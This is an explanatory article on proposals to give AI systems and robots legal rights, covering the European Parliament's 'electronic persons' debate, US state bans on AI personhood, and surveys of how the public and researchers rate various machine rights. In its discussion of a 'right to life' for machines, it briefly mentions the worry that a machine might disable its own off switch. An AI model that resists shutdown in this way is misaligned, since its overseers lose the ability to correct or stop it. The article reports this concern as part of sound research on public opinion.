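# Public opinion on legal rights for AI and robots, and how information and wording change it

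## What legal rights for machines would mean, and what has been proposed

A legal right is an entitlement that the law recognises and courts will enforce for its holder. Some lawyers, legislators and philosophers have proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots should hold such rights themselves. The proposed rights range from protection against cruel treatment to owning property, speaking freely and suing in court. Legal systems generally grant machines none of these. The closest to an exception is the honorary citizenship that Saudi Arabia gave a robot called Sophia in 2017. Several American legislators have tried to rule out legal rights for machines in advance. Researchers have also asked the public about such rights, but the answers are hard to interpret without some idea of what giving a machine a right would involve.

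### Personhood as a bundle of rights

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties. A legal person need not be human. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, but it cannot vote. A child has rights from birth but cannot vote or bring a lawsuit alone. New Zealand law treats the Whanganui River as a legal person, and Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to exist and to maintain its vital cycles.

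In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, an experiment with 1,270 US online participants, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) conclude from such cases that legal personhood is divisible, so a legislature can grant some of its rights and withhold others. Even for humans, these rights have changed over time. The law once treated slaves as property and denied women the vote. Legal scholars also disagree about what should qualify an entity for personhood. Some have proposed the capacity to perform cognitive tasks and others an awareness of one's own rights, but a company would struggle to meet either test without the people who run it.

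Researchers sometimes ask about standing, the right to bring a claim before a court, separately from other legal rights. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites two surveys of legal academics. Among more than 500 professors at leading US law schools, just over 6% counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Among 500 professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to a sentient AI, meaning one that can feel pleasure and pain. Only the standing question specified a sentient AI, so the gap between the results is a poor measure of how far lawyers separate standing from personhood.

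### Moral consideration, duties and rights

Someone who agrees that people should not treat robots cruelly could have any of three beliefs in mind.

One claim is that the robot deserves moral consideration, meaning that what happens to it matters morally. People who argue for this usually appeal to sentience. A literature review by Harris and Anthis found that sentience is among the most common criteria for moral consideration.

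Another view is that humans have duties about how they treat robots, whether or not the robots feel anything. Kant argued that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other, and the robot ethicist Kate Darling has extended the argument to social robots. A law based on this argument would work much like animal cruelty laws. It would restrict what owners may do to their robots, for the sake of other humans, but give the robots no rights.

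The remaining belief is that the robot itself holds a right, so that someone could go to court in its name.

A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. A company has rights, although nobody thinks it can suffer. Someone may think that a sentient machine's pain matters a great deal and still oppose giving it property or access to the courts. Someone who supports protection from cruelty in a survey may only be endorsing a rule for human behaviour. The 2020 experiment included that item because of Darling's argument about humans.

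### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The proposal that made the subject prominent was about none of this. It was about who pays when a robot causes damage.

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, drafted a report for its legal affairs committee, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). She asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to explore several ways of handling liability. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new status as "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they caused. Delvaux also described a possible fund for robots. The fund could make investments and take in donations or payments for the robots' services.

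She reasoned that existing rules let an injured person claim against a maker, operator, owner or user whose conduct led to the harm and who could have foreseen and avoided it. The injured person could also claim against a producer, but had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage. If a robot that learns from its own experience did something that no human foresaw, and the victim could not identify a defect, there might be nobody to claim against.

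The European Parliament adopted a revised text on 16 February 2017. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists electronic personhood last of six options for the Commission to study, after various arrangements for insurance, compensation funds, limited liability and registration. The text drops the phrase about "specific rights and obligations" and keeps only a status of electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause, to be considered "in the long run". Members also reversed Delvaux's principle that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear. Under the adopted version, whoever trained the robot bears more responsibility the more autonomous it is and the longer its training lasted, and for the present a human must bear the responsibility.

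Sources differ on the size of the majority. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* procedure file gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution passed comfortably on either count, but it was not binding, and the Commission could refuse as long as it gave reasons.

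In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing the proposed legal status for robots. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries in April, and *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) reported 257 by 8 June. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quoted the signatories as calling the status "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought science fiction and excitable press coverage had led Parliament to overrate what even the most advanced robots could do.

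The signatories argued that modelling a robot's legal status on that of a human being would give it human rights, such as dignity and integrity, which could conflict with the rights of actual humans. They rejected the company model because a company has people who represent and direct it, while an autonomous robot is supposed to have none. They also rejected the Anglo-American trust as a model. If personhood is divisible, however, their argument about human rights looks weaker than they supposed, because a legislature could give a robot only a duty to pay damages. The 2017 text describes something close to this.

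Delvaux likewise replied, in Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (2018), that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to look into the legal questions. This fairly describes the adopted text, though her own draft had included the phrase "specific rights" without listing any. Lima and colleagues attribute the softer wording to a backlash from experts. The open letter cannot have caused the change, because it came more than a year after the vote.

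The Commission published its own plans for AI on 25 April 2018, and the EU has not created electronic persons since. In October 2020 Parliament itself backed away from the idea, saying in a resolution on civil liability for AI that it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

### The case for electronic personhood, and the case against

Supporters of legal personhood for robots argue that it would help victims get compensation. For example, a delivery robot that has learned its routes from experience might injure a pedestrian, even though the maker built it without a defect and the owner could not have foreseen what it did. If the robot were a legal person with its own assets, the pedestrian could sue it and collect from those assets, much as people sue companies. Lima and colleagues report that some supporters also think partly protecting makers from unpredictable claims would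 encourage innovation, as similar protection did for companies. But compulsory insurance and a compensation fund could pay the pedestrian without creating a new legal person, and Parliament listed both ahead of electronic personhood. Personhood would add a defendant, which matters only if the insurance or the fund will not pay until a court has found somebody liable.

Opponents object that if the same arrangement makes the robot liable for damage, its maker may not be, and a firm could leave its riskiest work to a robot with very little money. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) summarised the signatories' complaint as letting manufacturers off the hook. Punishment is also a problem, because a robot has no money unless someone gives it some, and a fine paid from that money may deter nobody. Some opponents also deny that the gap exists.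 At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what robots do. Their judgement was about the robots of the time and would need checking again for later systems. Whether the arrangement would shield makers depends heavily on the size of the robot's compulsory fund, since a large fund would protect victims but a token one would protect the maker. Another of Parliament's six options would have deliberately shielded makers and owners by limiting their liability in return for paying into a compensation fund.

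### American laws against AI personhood

Legislators in some US states have moved to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such statute, House Bill 647, in 2022. It denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The sponsor, Representative Nichols, thought a limit was necessary because legal personhood was understood too permissively.

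Utah followed with House Bill 249, which the governor signed in March 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals and astronomical objects. The Utah Code (2024) defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of any legal person as well as those of a human individual, so the ban also covers giving AI the kind of legal status a company has.

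The objections to Utah's law came from environmental and animal-rights groups and were not about AI. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that the Senate voted 19 to 6 along party lines and that a national environmental group called for a veto. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged the statute in a Utah court as vague and unconstitutional on its face. Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026), a commercial copy of the code, still showed the section unchanged. Both states' laws list rivers and animals alongside AI, so neither law is a verdict on AI alone.

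Ohio's bill covers only AI and goes much further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, marriage, property and company office. It would make owners or users responsible for harm, make developers and manufacturers liable for defects, and void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable. Claggett shares the opponents' concern that people could use AI personhood to shield themselves from liability. He wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* quotes him. The declaration about sentience is unnecessary for that purpose, since companies are legal persons without being sentient. The bill had not become law by late 2026,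 when the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page showed it still in a House committee.

In Missouri, Representative Christensen introduced a bill with nearly the same list as Utah's in 2025, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 721*.

### How researchers measure agreement and change

Much of the evidence on public opinion consists of average answers on a five-point scale. Participants read a statement, such as one that robots should receive payment for their work, and choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Lima and colleagues score these answers from −2 to +2, with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree", and call the mean the stance. If they ask again after giving people some information, they call the later mean minus the earlier one the stance-change.

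A mean does not show how the answers are spread. A mean stance of 0 could come from a group that is all undecided or from one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. A mean stance change of +0.4 could come from 40% of people moving up one step, or from 10% moving from strong opposition to strong support, while the rest did not change. Opinion can also shift noticeably while the average participant still disagrees.

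To compare results across questions and studies, researchers convert a difference into an effect size, written d or g:

effect size = (mean of one set of answers − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. A shift of 0.4 points is an effect size of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 1, but about 0.31 if it is 1.3. Hedges' g, the version of effect size used in the 2020 experiment, includes a small correction for sample size that makes little difference with hundreds of participants.

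If the answers in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, an effect of 0.44 puts about 67% of one group above the other group's mean, compared with 54% for an effect of 0.1 and 50% for no effect. These percentages are only rough guides to the size of an effect, because answers on a five-point scale are never exactly normal and those on unpopular proposals cluster at "strongly disagree". Lima and colleagues call an effect of 0.3 moderate, though the common rule of thumb puts a medium effect at 0.5.

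## Which rights people accept and which they reject

On average, participants in the 2020 experiment opposed ten of the eleven rights and mildly favoured the other, protection from cruel treatment. Two other surveys used different lists of rights, and participants in one of them were asked to assume that the AI had experiences of its own. In both, support was higher for looking after machines than for letting them vote or run their own affairs, though some rights were exceptions.

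### How the 2020 experiment worked

Lima and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants had to have completed at least 500 tasks, with an approval rate above 95%. The researchers kept 1,270 people after excluding anyone who failed a comprehension check more than once, shared an internet address with another participant, or spent more than five minutes on the reading material.

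The typical participant finished the survey in about six minutes, so the answers are quick reactions to an unfamiliar question. Nearly three-quarters were between 25 and 49, about two-thirds had a college or graduate education, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 48% to 28%. Since younger people and liberals supported the rights more, the sample probably overstates support among Americans as a whole.

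Each participant read about either "robots" or "AI programs", and for some participants, the statements also said these were fully autonomous. Participants rated their agreement with eleven statements, one for each right. The statements appeared in random order, each in one of three randomly chosen phrasings. Participants then read one of four short corrections about who can hold legal rights and rated all eleven rights again. The ratings below are from the first round, averaged across the phrasings and the descriptions of the machine.

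### Why these eleven rights

Lima and colleagues chose rights that scholars had proposed for machines, that some non-human entity already holds, or that bear directly on AI and robots.

Companies already have the rights to sue, hold assets and make contracts. Robots would need the rights to sue and hold assets under proposals for fining them or compensating their victims. The right to make contracts was included because people already deal with automatic bidders on auction sites. Their agreement is currently with the company behind the bidder, and this right would let them contract with the bidder itself.

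AI-generated work suggested two more rights, copyright and free speech. One AI portrait had sold for $432,000, which raised the question of who should hold the copyright in such pictures. News organisations were also publishing articles written by software, and a right to free speech would make it harder for a government to suppress an AI's output as harmful or fake news.

The right to a nationality came from Sophia's honorary Saudi citizenship. The rights to choose an occupation and to be paid came from several writers' comparison of robots to slaves, who could not choose their work and were not paid for it.

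Lima and colleagues describe two of the rights, privacy and life, as provocations. European data protection law pushes AI systems towards transparency, but a right to privacy would let a system withhold its information from its own users. The right to life draws on the finding that people are reluctant to switch off social robots, while some researchers worry that a machine might disable its own off switch. The last right, against cruel punishment and treatment, came from Darling's argument about cruelty.

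Participants rated the statements without these explanations. For example, people who read that robots should be able to possess assets were not told that the purpose might be to give a court something to confiscate.

### The first ratings

The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The last column compares these answers with those of a second, smaller sample.

| Right | Mean first rating | Overlap with the second sample |
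|---|---|---|
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | +0.171 | 0.881 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.391 | 0.820 |
| Copyright | −0.392 | 0.775 |
| Privacy | −0.577 | 0.842 |
| Choosing an occupation | −0.739 | 0.776 |
| Pay for work | −0.801 | 0.841 |
| Nationality | −0.807 | 0.767 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | 0.780 |
| Entering contracts | −0.863 | 0.755 |
| Life | −0.964 | 0.762 |
| Holding assets | −0.980 | 0.749 |

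Lima and colleagues print the figure for contracts without a minus sign, but it must be negative because they also report that the mean rose by 0.292 to −0.566 after the corrections.

The opposition is moderate. Even for assets, the mean corresponds to "somewhat disagree", and the mean for protection from cruelty is much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". With 1,270 participants, each mean is probably accurate to within about 0.07, so the mean for protection from cruelty is clearly above neutral in this sample. Speech and copyright are effectively tied, as are life and assets.

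The results suggest little public support for electronic personhood as a way of compensating victims, since the two rights it depends on, lawsuits and assets, are both near the bottom of the table. However, the lawsuit item is hard to interpret because it combined suing with being sued. Someone may want robots to be sued for damage without wanting them to sue others, and a single rating cannot show which half people disliked.

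Lima and colleagues suggest some reasons for the other low ratings. People who buy a robot may not want to pay it wages as well. People may also picture machines built for one job, which makes a right to choose an occupation seem odd. Freedom of speech may have been rated comparatively well because Americans value it highly. These are guesses, since the survey did not ask participants for their reasons.

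### The check on a matched sample

Mechanical Turk workers don't represent the US population, so Lima and colleagues repeated the experiment with 164 US residents whom the research firm Qualtrics recruited to match that population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights in a similar order. The rank correlation between them (1 means an identical order, 0 means no relation) was 0.855 for the first ratings and 0.664 for the ratings after the corrections.

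A rank correlation does not measure the overall level of support, so it would have been the same if everyone in the second sample had answered one step lower on every right. Lima and colleagues did not compare the levels, because the second survey looked different on screen, but they calculated how much the two distributions of answers overlapped. For assets the overlap was 0.749, so about a quarter of the answers in one sample would have to change to match the other. With 164 people, chance would typically produce a mismatch of about 6% or 7%. The two groups therefore probably differed on assets and several other rights, either because different kinds of people answered or because of the new layout.

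A sample of 164 also leaves each mean uncertain by roughly 0.2 points in either direction, which is larger than the mild support for protection from cruelty in the main sample and larger than the gap between suing and holding assets. The check is decent evidence that the broad order of the rights is not specific to Mechanical Turk, but it is too small to establish that Americans in general favour protecting robots from cruelty.

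### Darling's argument for protecting robots

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, considered an unusual justification for the one right that participants favoured, asking whether the emotions people project onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protections for them.

*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, published in IEEE Spectrum, starts its argument by pointing out that people talk to their Roomba vacuum cleaners and feel grateful to them. A robot that also responds to social gestures, makes expressive sounds and moves its face can produce a much stronger reaction. Owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs knew the dogs were machines but regularly attributed mental states to them.

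She then applies Kant's argument about animals. The law blog barnoldlaw (2012) quotes what appears to be the passage from her article, "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". If the same is true of lifelike robots, protecting them might encourage adults and children to behave better towards each other. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Kate Darling*, she said she worried that abusing robots might desensitise people. She was not worried about harm to a robot's inner mind, because robots were not yet even as smart as insects.

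The argument depends on whether cruelty to robots makes people crueler to other humans. Darling, quoted by the MIT Alumni Association, has said that the answer is unknown. People have long argued over a similar claim about violent video games.

*Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013), a set of notes on one of Darling's talks, records an objection to a workshop in which she had asked people to torture Pleos, a type of toy robot dinosaur. The objection was that the workshop could have used stuffed animals, and that people probably would not have worried as much about those. Darling replied that the psychologist Sherry Turkle had found evidence that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. That evidence makes it plausible that robots affect people differently, but it does not show that hurting a robot makes anyone crueller.

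The other objection came from Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center, who thought Darling was really making an argument about character. He pointed out that the law usually forbids things because of their consequences. If cruelty to robots had no effect on how people treat each other, a legislature would need another reason to ban it.

Darling gives another reason in a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013). She assumes that society wants to protect animals because people are attached to them, whatever the animals' capacities. People become attached to robots too, so the same reasoning could extend to them. This argument would hold even if the Kantian claim about cruelty were false, but it would cover only the robots that people care about.

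Someone might oppose cruelty to robots because they worry about what it does to people, are fond of a particular robot, or dislike seeing other people's property smashed. None of these reasons requires believing that robots suffer. Support fell when the statement used the word "right", which is partly why Lima and colleagues conclude that participants objected to cruelty but did not think a right was the way to prevent it. Their results do not fit Darling's argument neatly, because she was writing about lifelike robots and they report no difference on this item between robots and AI programs, which have no body.

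### Rights for AI that has experiences

The 2020 statements did not specify whether the machine could feel anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) removed that ambiguity in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults recruited to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so enthusiasm for it is unlikely to explain who replied.

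In the survey, a system has "subjective experience" if it has its own point of view on the world, whether through perceiving things or feeling pleasure and pain. This is slightly broader than sentience, since a system could in principle see without feeling good or bad about anything. Respondents had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had such experience, then say what the system should have. About 340 members of the public and 232 researchers answered each item.

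| The AI system should... | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% / 24% | 48% / 28% |
| be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% / 33% | 43% / 37% |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% / 28% | 57% / 19% |
| have "computing rights" | 49% / 29% | 35% / 40% |
| be able to express some civil and political rights | 36% / 48% | 29% / 49% |
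| have the autonomy to act free of others' control | 33% / 51% | 29% / 57% |

The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know. Computing rights included updates, maintenance, access to energy and self-development, while civil and political rights included free expression, citizenship and voting. Because the groups were small, each percentage could be off by about five points for the public and about six for the researchers.

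Members of the public supported computing rights about as much as legal protection from harm. Dreksler and colleagues group computing rights with autonomy and civil and political rights as the least supported, which fairly describes the answers of the researchers surveyed but not the public's. The difference between the two groups on computing rights was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, while the researchers' greater support for legal protection was not significant after the same correction.

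Even when asked to assume that the AI had experiences, less than half of each group supported civil and political rights for it, and just under half of the public supported legal protection. Fear may be part of the reason, since 59% of the public in the same survey thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Some people may also have struggled to accept the premise, since the public's median estimate of the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 was 5%. Because the survey asked about an imagined system, the percentages are a poor guide to how many people would have given rights to the chatbots of the time.

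Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, where welfare could mean rights, interests or well-being. The words "for their own sake" exclude Darling's argument that robots should be protected for the sake of humans. Among the public, 91% agreed for animals, 91% for the environment and 49% for business corporations and organisations. For AI with subjective experience, only 43% agreed and 32% disagreed. Agreement among the researchers surveyed was similar: 91% for animals, 90% for the environment, 47% for businesses and 46% for AI with subjective experience.

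Support for protecting AI without subjective experience was much lower, at 22% of the public and 12% of researchers. The capacity for experience therefore made a large difference, but support for protecting AI that had it was still far below support for protecting animals. People do not seem to require this capacity in everything they want to protect, since support for protecting the environment was as high as for animals, even though rivers and mountains feel nothing.

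### Which rights people group together

Lima and colleagues grouped the rights in their study by subject, into legal, social and private ones. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) instead grouped rights by how participants answered. They surveyed 439 people online: 200 from the United States in April 2020, and 97 from Europe and 142 from Asia in May 2021. Participants rated how strongly they opposed or favoured 20 rights for robots on a seven-point scale, where 4 is the middle.

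Most of the rights came from human rights treaties, with references to biology removed. The right to food became access to energy, the right to health became updates and maintenance, and the right to education became developing new capabilities. The right not to be "terminated indefinitely" came from a draft declaration on animal rights, with "indefinitely" added because a robot that is switched off can usually be switched on again.

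The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds items people tend to answer in similar ways. It produced two groups of rights:

- *Sociopolitical rights*: voting, standing for election, owning property, making copies of itself, crossing borders, deciding for itself, fair wages, pursuing robots' collective interests, not being terminated, entering contracts, shaping its own biography, blocking services and free expression.
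- *Robot rights*: updates and maintenance, access to energy, not being abused, developing new capabilities, a fair trial and processing the data it collects.

The twentieth right, to pursue happiness, did not fit clearly into either group. On average, people favoured the robot rights (mean support 5.02) and leaned against the sociopolitical rights (3.47).

Protection from abuse seems out of place in the same group as software updates, but De Graaf and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought of abuse as damage to someone's property. They also admit that people may have read several of these items as operating requirements. Someone can agree that a robot should have electricity because it needs it to work, without thinking the robot is entitled to anything. If participants read the items this way, the mean of 5.02 overstates acceptance of robot rights in any legal sense.

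People's general attitude also matters more than the division between the two groups of rights. People who favoured one right tended to favour the others, so the first factor accounted for 55% of the variation in answers and the second for only 9%. De Graaf and colleagues sorted participants into three clusters by their views, and all three preferred robot rights to sociopolitical ones. The friendliest cluster, with 99 people, supported both kinds, averaging 5.31 even for sociopolitical rights. The most sceptical, with 93, opposed both, averaging 3.32 for robot rights and 1.84 for sociopolitical ones. The 245 people in between favoured robot rights, at 5.19, but not sociopolitical ones, at 3.34.

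People's beliefs about what future robots will be able to do helped predict which rights they supported. In the middle cluster, people who expected robots to have emotions were more willing to grant sociopolitical rights, and this belief accounted for 19% of the variation in their answers. In the other two clusters, the belief that robots would be able to think was a better predictor. For robot rights, the main predictor in the friendliest and middle clusters was the belief that robots would be able to interact with the world by learning, talking and moving around. Among the sceptics, the belief that robots would be able to think was again the better predictor.

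De Graaf and colleagues conclude that people will have to agree on what robots can become before they can agree on robots' rights. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show that beliefs about capacities cause support for rights, because people who like robots may both credit them with more abilities and want to give them more rights. The particular predictors also look unstable. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) had already analysed the 200 American participants separately. They found nearly the same two groups of rights, with means of 5.11 and 3.43, but in that analysis the friendliest cluster's support for sociopolitical rights depended on whether people expected robots to have emotions. Both papers used a method that tries many predictors and keeps the ones that fit best, and such results often change when more data are added. Since the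 same Americans appear in both papers, the similar groupings are not independent confirmation.

### Does protection come before power?

At first glance, all three studies seem to show that people are willing to protect machines but not to give them power. Protection here means limiting what others may do to a machine, while power means being able to do things that bind or affect other people, such as owning property, making contracts, suing or voting.

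Much of the evidence suggests that people accept protections for AI and robots more readily than civil, political or economic rights. In the 2020 experiment, protection from cruelty ranked first, while rights involving assets, contracts and lawsuits ranked near the bottom. In the 2024 survey, both the public and the researchers surveyed preferred care and legal protection to civil and political rights. In the third study, the right not to be abused was in the popular group, while voting and property rights were in the unpopular group. This agreement is reassuring because the studies used different lists of rights and different samples, and people in one of them assumed that the AI had experiences.

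The right to life is the clearest exception. A rule against switching off robots is a protection, like a rule against cruelty, but participants in the 2020 experiment rejected it almost as firmly as the right to hold assets. De Graaf and colleagues' results point in the same direction, since answers about termination correlated with those about voting and property. However, they published averages only for whole groups of rights, so we can't tell how participants rated termination itself. Dreksler and colleagues did not ask about termination.

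Some of the more acceptable rights would give robots power rather than protection. Copyright, which lets its holder stop other people from copying a work, was far more acceptable than the right to hold assets. The right to develop new capabilities, which would make a robot more powerful, is in the same popular group as the rights to maintenance and electricity.

The amount of control people would have to give up may better explain which rights they accept. Banning owners from tormenting a robot takes away far less control than banning them from turning it off. In the 2024 survey, the public's least popular item was autonomy, which would free the AI from control by others altogether. Loss of control explains views on the right to life, but it explains views on copyright less well, and it explains views on developing new capabilities only if people imagine something like a routine upgrade.

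None of the three studies measured how much control people thought they would lose by granting a right. Researchers could test whether this affects support by keeping the protection the same and varying the loss of control. For example, they could ask people about a ban on switching off a robot that its owner no longer uses, and then about the same ban for a robot that has started to malfunction.

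## How the description of the machine changes support

The survey by De Graaf and colleagues did not show whether believing that robots can think or feel makes people more willing to give them rights. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different descriptions of a machine and asking everyone the same questions.

How a machine is described changes people's answers, mostly by modest amounts. People become more willing to treat machines well after reading about one that is autonomous or sentient, but autonomy also makes machines seem more dangerous. Most of the experiments asked about moral treatment, not legal rights.

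### "Robots", "AI programs" and "fully autonomous robots"

In the 2020 experiment by Lima and colleagues, support for rights did not detectably differ overall between people who read about robots and people who read about AI programs, before or after the corrections. The one exception they mention is the right to sue and be sued, which participants favoured slightly more for AI programs (g = 0.183 before the correction and 0.117 after). With roughly 635 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 0.183 on any of the eleven rights. The researchers do not explain the gap.

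Adding "fully autonomous" to the description of the machine raised support for rights by g = 0.104 before the correction and 0.170 after. Even with the larger effect, only about 57% of the people who read about autonomous machines would support rights more than the average person who read the description without those words.

Lima and colleagues report an autonomy effect before the correction on only one individual right, suing and being sued (0.135). After the correction, they report effects on suing (0.140), copyright (0.154), free speech (0.130) and life (0.160), but none on protection from cruelty, the one right that participants favoured. This makes some sense, because a machine's independence matters for whether it could bring a lawsuit or write an article, but matters little for whether anyone can hurt it. The right to life fits this explanation less well. Chance alone could produce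 a difference of about 0.11 on any single right, and most of these effects are only slightly larger than that.

The extra words may have had small effects because many people probably picture robots as fairly independent already. Participants were also answering quickly and may have paid more attention to the right in question than to the adjective describing the robot.

### An assistant called Corion

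Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) used much stronger descriptions in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two, so the researchers wanted to separate their effects.

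In three pilot studies, 374 people defined autonomy and sentience, ranked the capacities that belong to each and tried out the descriptions. Participants associated autonomy with independence, self-control and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mainly with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness and intelligence. They associated free will with both, so the two ideas overlap in people's minds as well as in films.

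Participants in the experiments read seven statements and a short example about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The autonomous version "can turn themselves on at any time" and abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous version "cannot turn themselves on ever" and stays off until somebody has a new calculation for it. The sentient version "felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room", while the non-sentient version felt nothing.

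Everyone then read the same story about Corion's working day. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss tells Corion that it is to blame for a mistake and must work overtime, although its colleagues can stop. Afterwards participants answered questions on four subjects, using scales from 1 to 7:

- *Moral treatment*, with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".
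- *Fairness*, such as whether considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs.
- *Perceived harm*, such as whether robots and AIs may harm future generations.
- *Support for bans* on advanced AI developments, such as AI-enhanced humans.

These questions were about robots and AIs in general, so the experiments measured how much describing one assistant, Corion, changes opinions about all of them. The effect on how people would treat Corion itself could be larger.

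The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only Corion's autonomy. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the non-autonomous version's autonomy at 12 on average and the autonomous version's at 75. The second experiment, with 256 people, varied only sentience, and participants rated the non-sentient version's sentience at 6 and the sentient version's at 69. These ratings show that participants understood the descriptions, but not that they thought such a machine could exist.

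In the third experiment, 741 people read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth repeated this with 1,451 people but left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with participants' own ideas of what the words mean.

The table gives the effect sizes. Those for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics, and "ns" means not statistically significant.

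| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 (ns) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.14 (ns) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | under 0.1 (ns) | under 0.1 (ns) |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (ns) | under 0.1 (ns) | under 0.1 (ns) | 0.30 | −0.15 | under 0.1 (ns) |

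The effect of 0.44 on moral treatment is about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. So even the larger effects on moral attitudes are modest, given how much the descriptions differed.

These effects are still mostly larger than the autonomy effects in the 2020 experiment, perhaps partly because the comparison groups differed. Lima and colleagues compared "fully autonomous robots" with plain "robots", which people could imagine however they liked. Pauketat and colleagues compared a machine that pursues its own interests with one that cannot switch itself on. They also asked about respect and fairness, which people may grant a machine more readily than a right to own property.

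### Whether autonomy or sentience matters more

In the first two experiments, autonomy had a larger effect on moral treatment (0.44) than sentience did (0.24). But when Pauketat and colleagues combined the results of all four experiments in a meta-analysis, sentience had the larger average effect, 0.90 compared with 0.70 for autonomy.

The results seem to contradict each other mainly because only two of the meta-analysis's seven outcomes, moral treatment and fairness, concern how people should treat AI. Three others are ratings of Corion itself: how autonomous it is, how sentient it is, and how much of a mind it has. In the first two experiments, the effect of autonomy on these three ratings averages about 2.0 and the effect of sentience about 2.2, while on the four outcomes in the table they average 0.29 and 0.28. The overall average therefore mostly reflects what people thought about Corion's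 mind. The result held when the researchers left out the ratings of autonomy and sentience, but that check still included the rating of mind, on which sentience had a much larger effect than autonomy (2.14 against 1.47).

Autonomy had the larger effect on moral treatment in the early results, but that may also have been due to chance. The figures come from two separate groups of about 250 people, and groups that small could easily show a gap of 0.2 even if the true effects were equal. Experiments 3 and 4 are better evidence because they were larger and varied both qualities in the same sample. Sentience had the larger effect on moral treatment in both, clearly in experiment 3 and narrowly in experiment 4. Weighting every experiment by its size gives effects of roughly 0.3 for sentience and 0.25 for autonomy, a much smaller difference than the headline result of the meta-analysis.

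People also inferred sentience from autonomy. In experiment 1, participants read nothing about Corion's feelings, but they rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher for sentience. Some of the effect of autonomy may therefore have come from the feelings they imagined. In experiments 3 and 4, where the text specified whether Corion could feel, the effect of autonomy on moral treatment was about half as large. This drop is consistent with that explanation, but it could also be due to chance.

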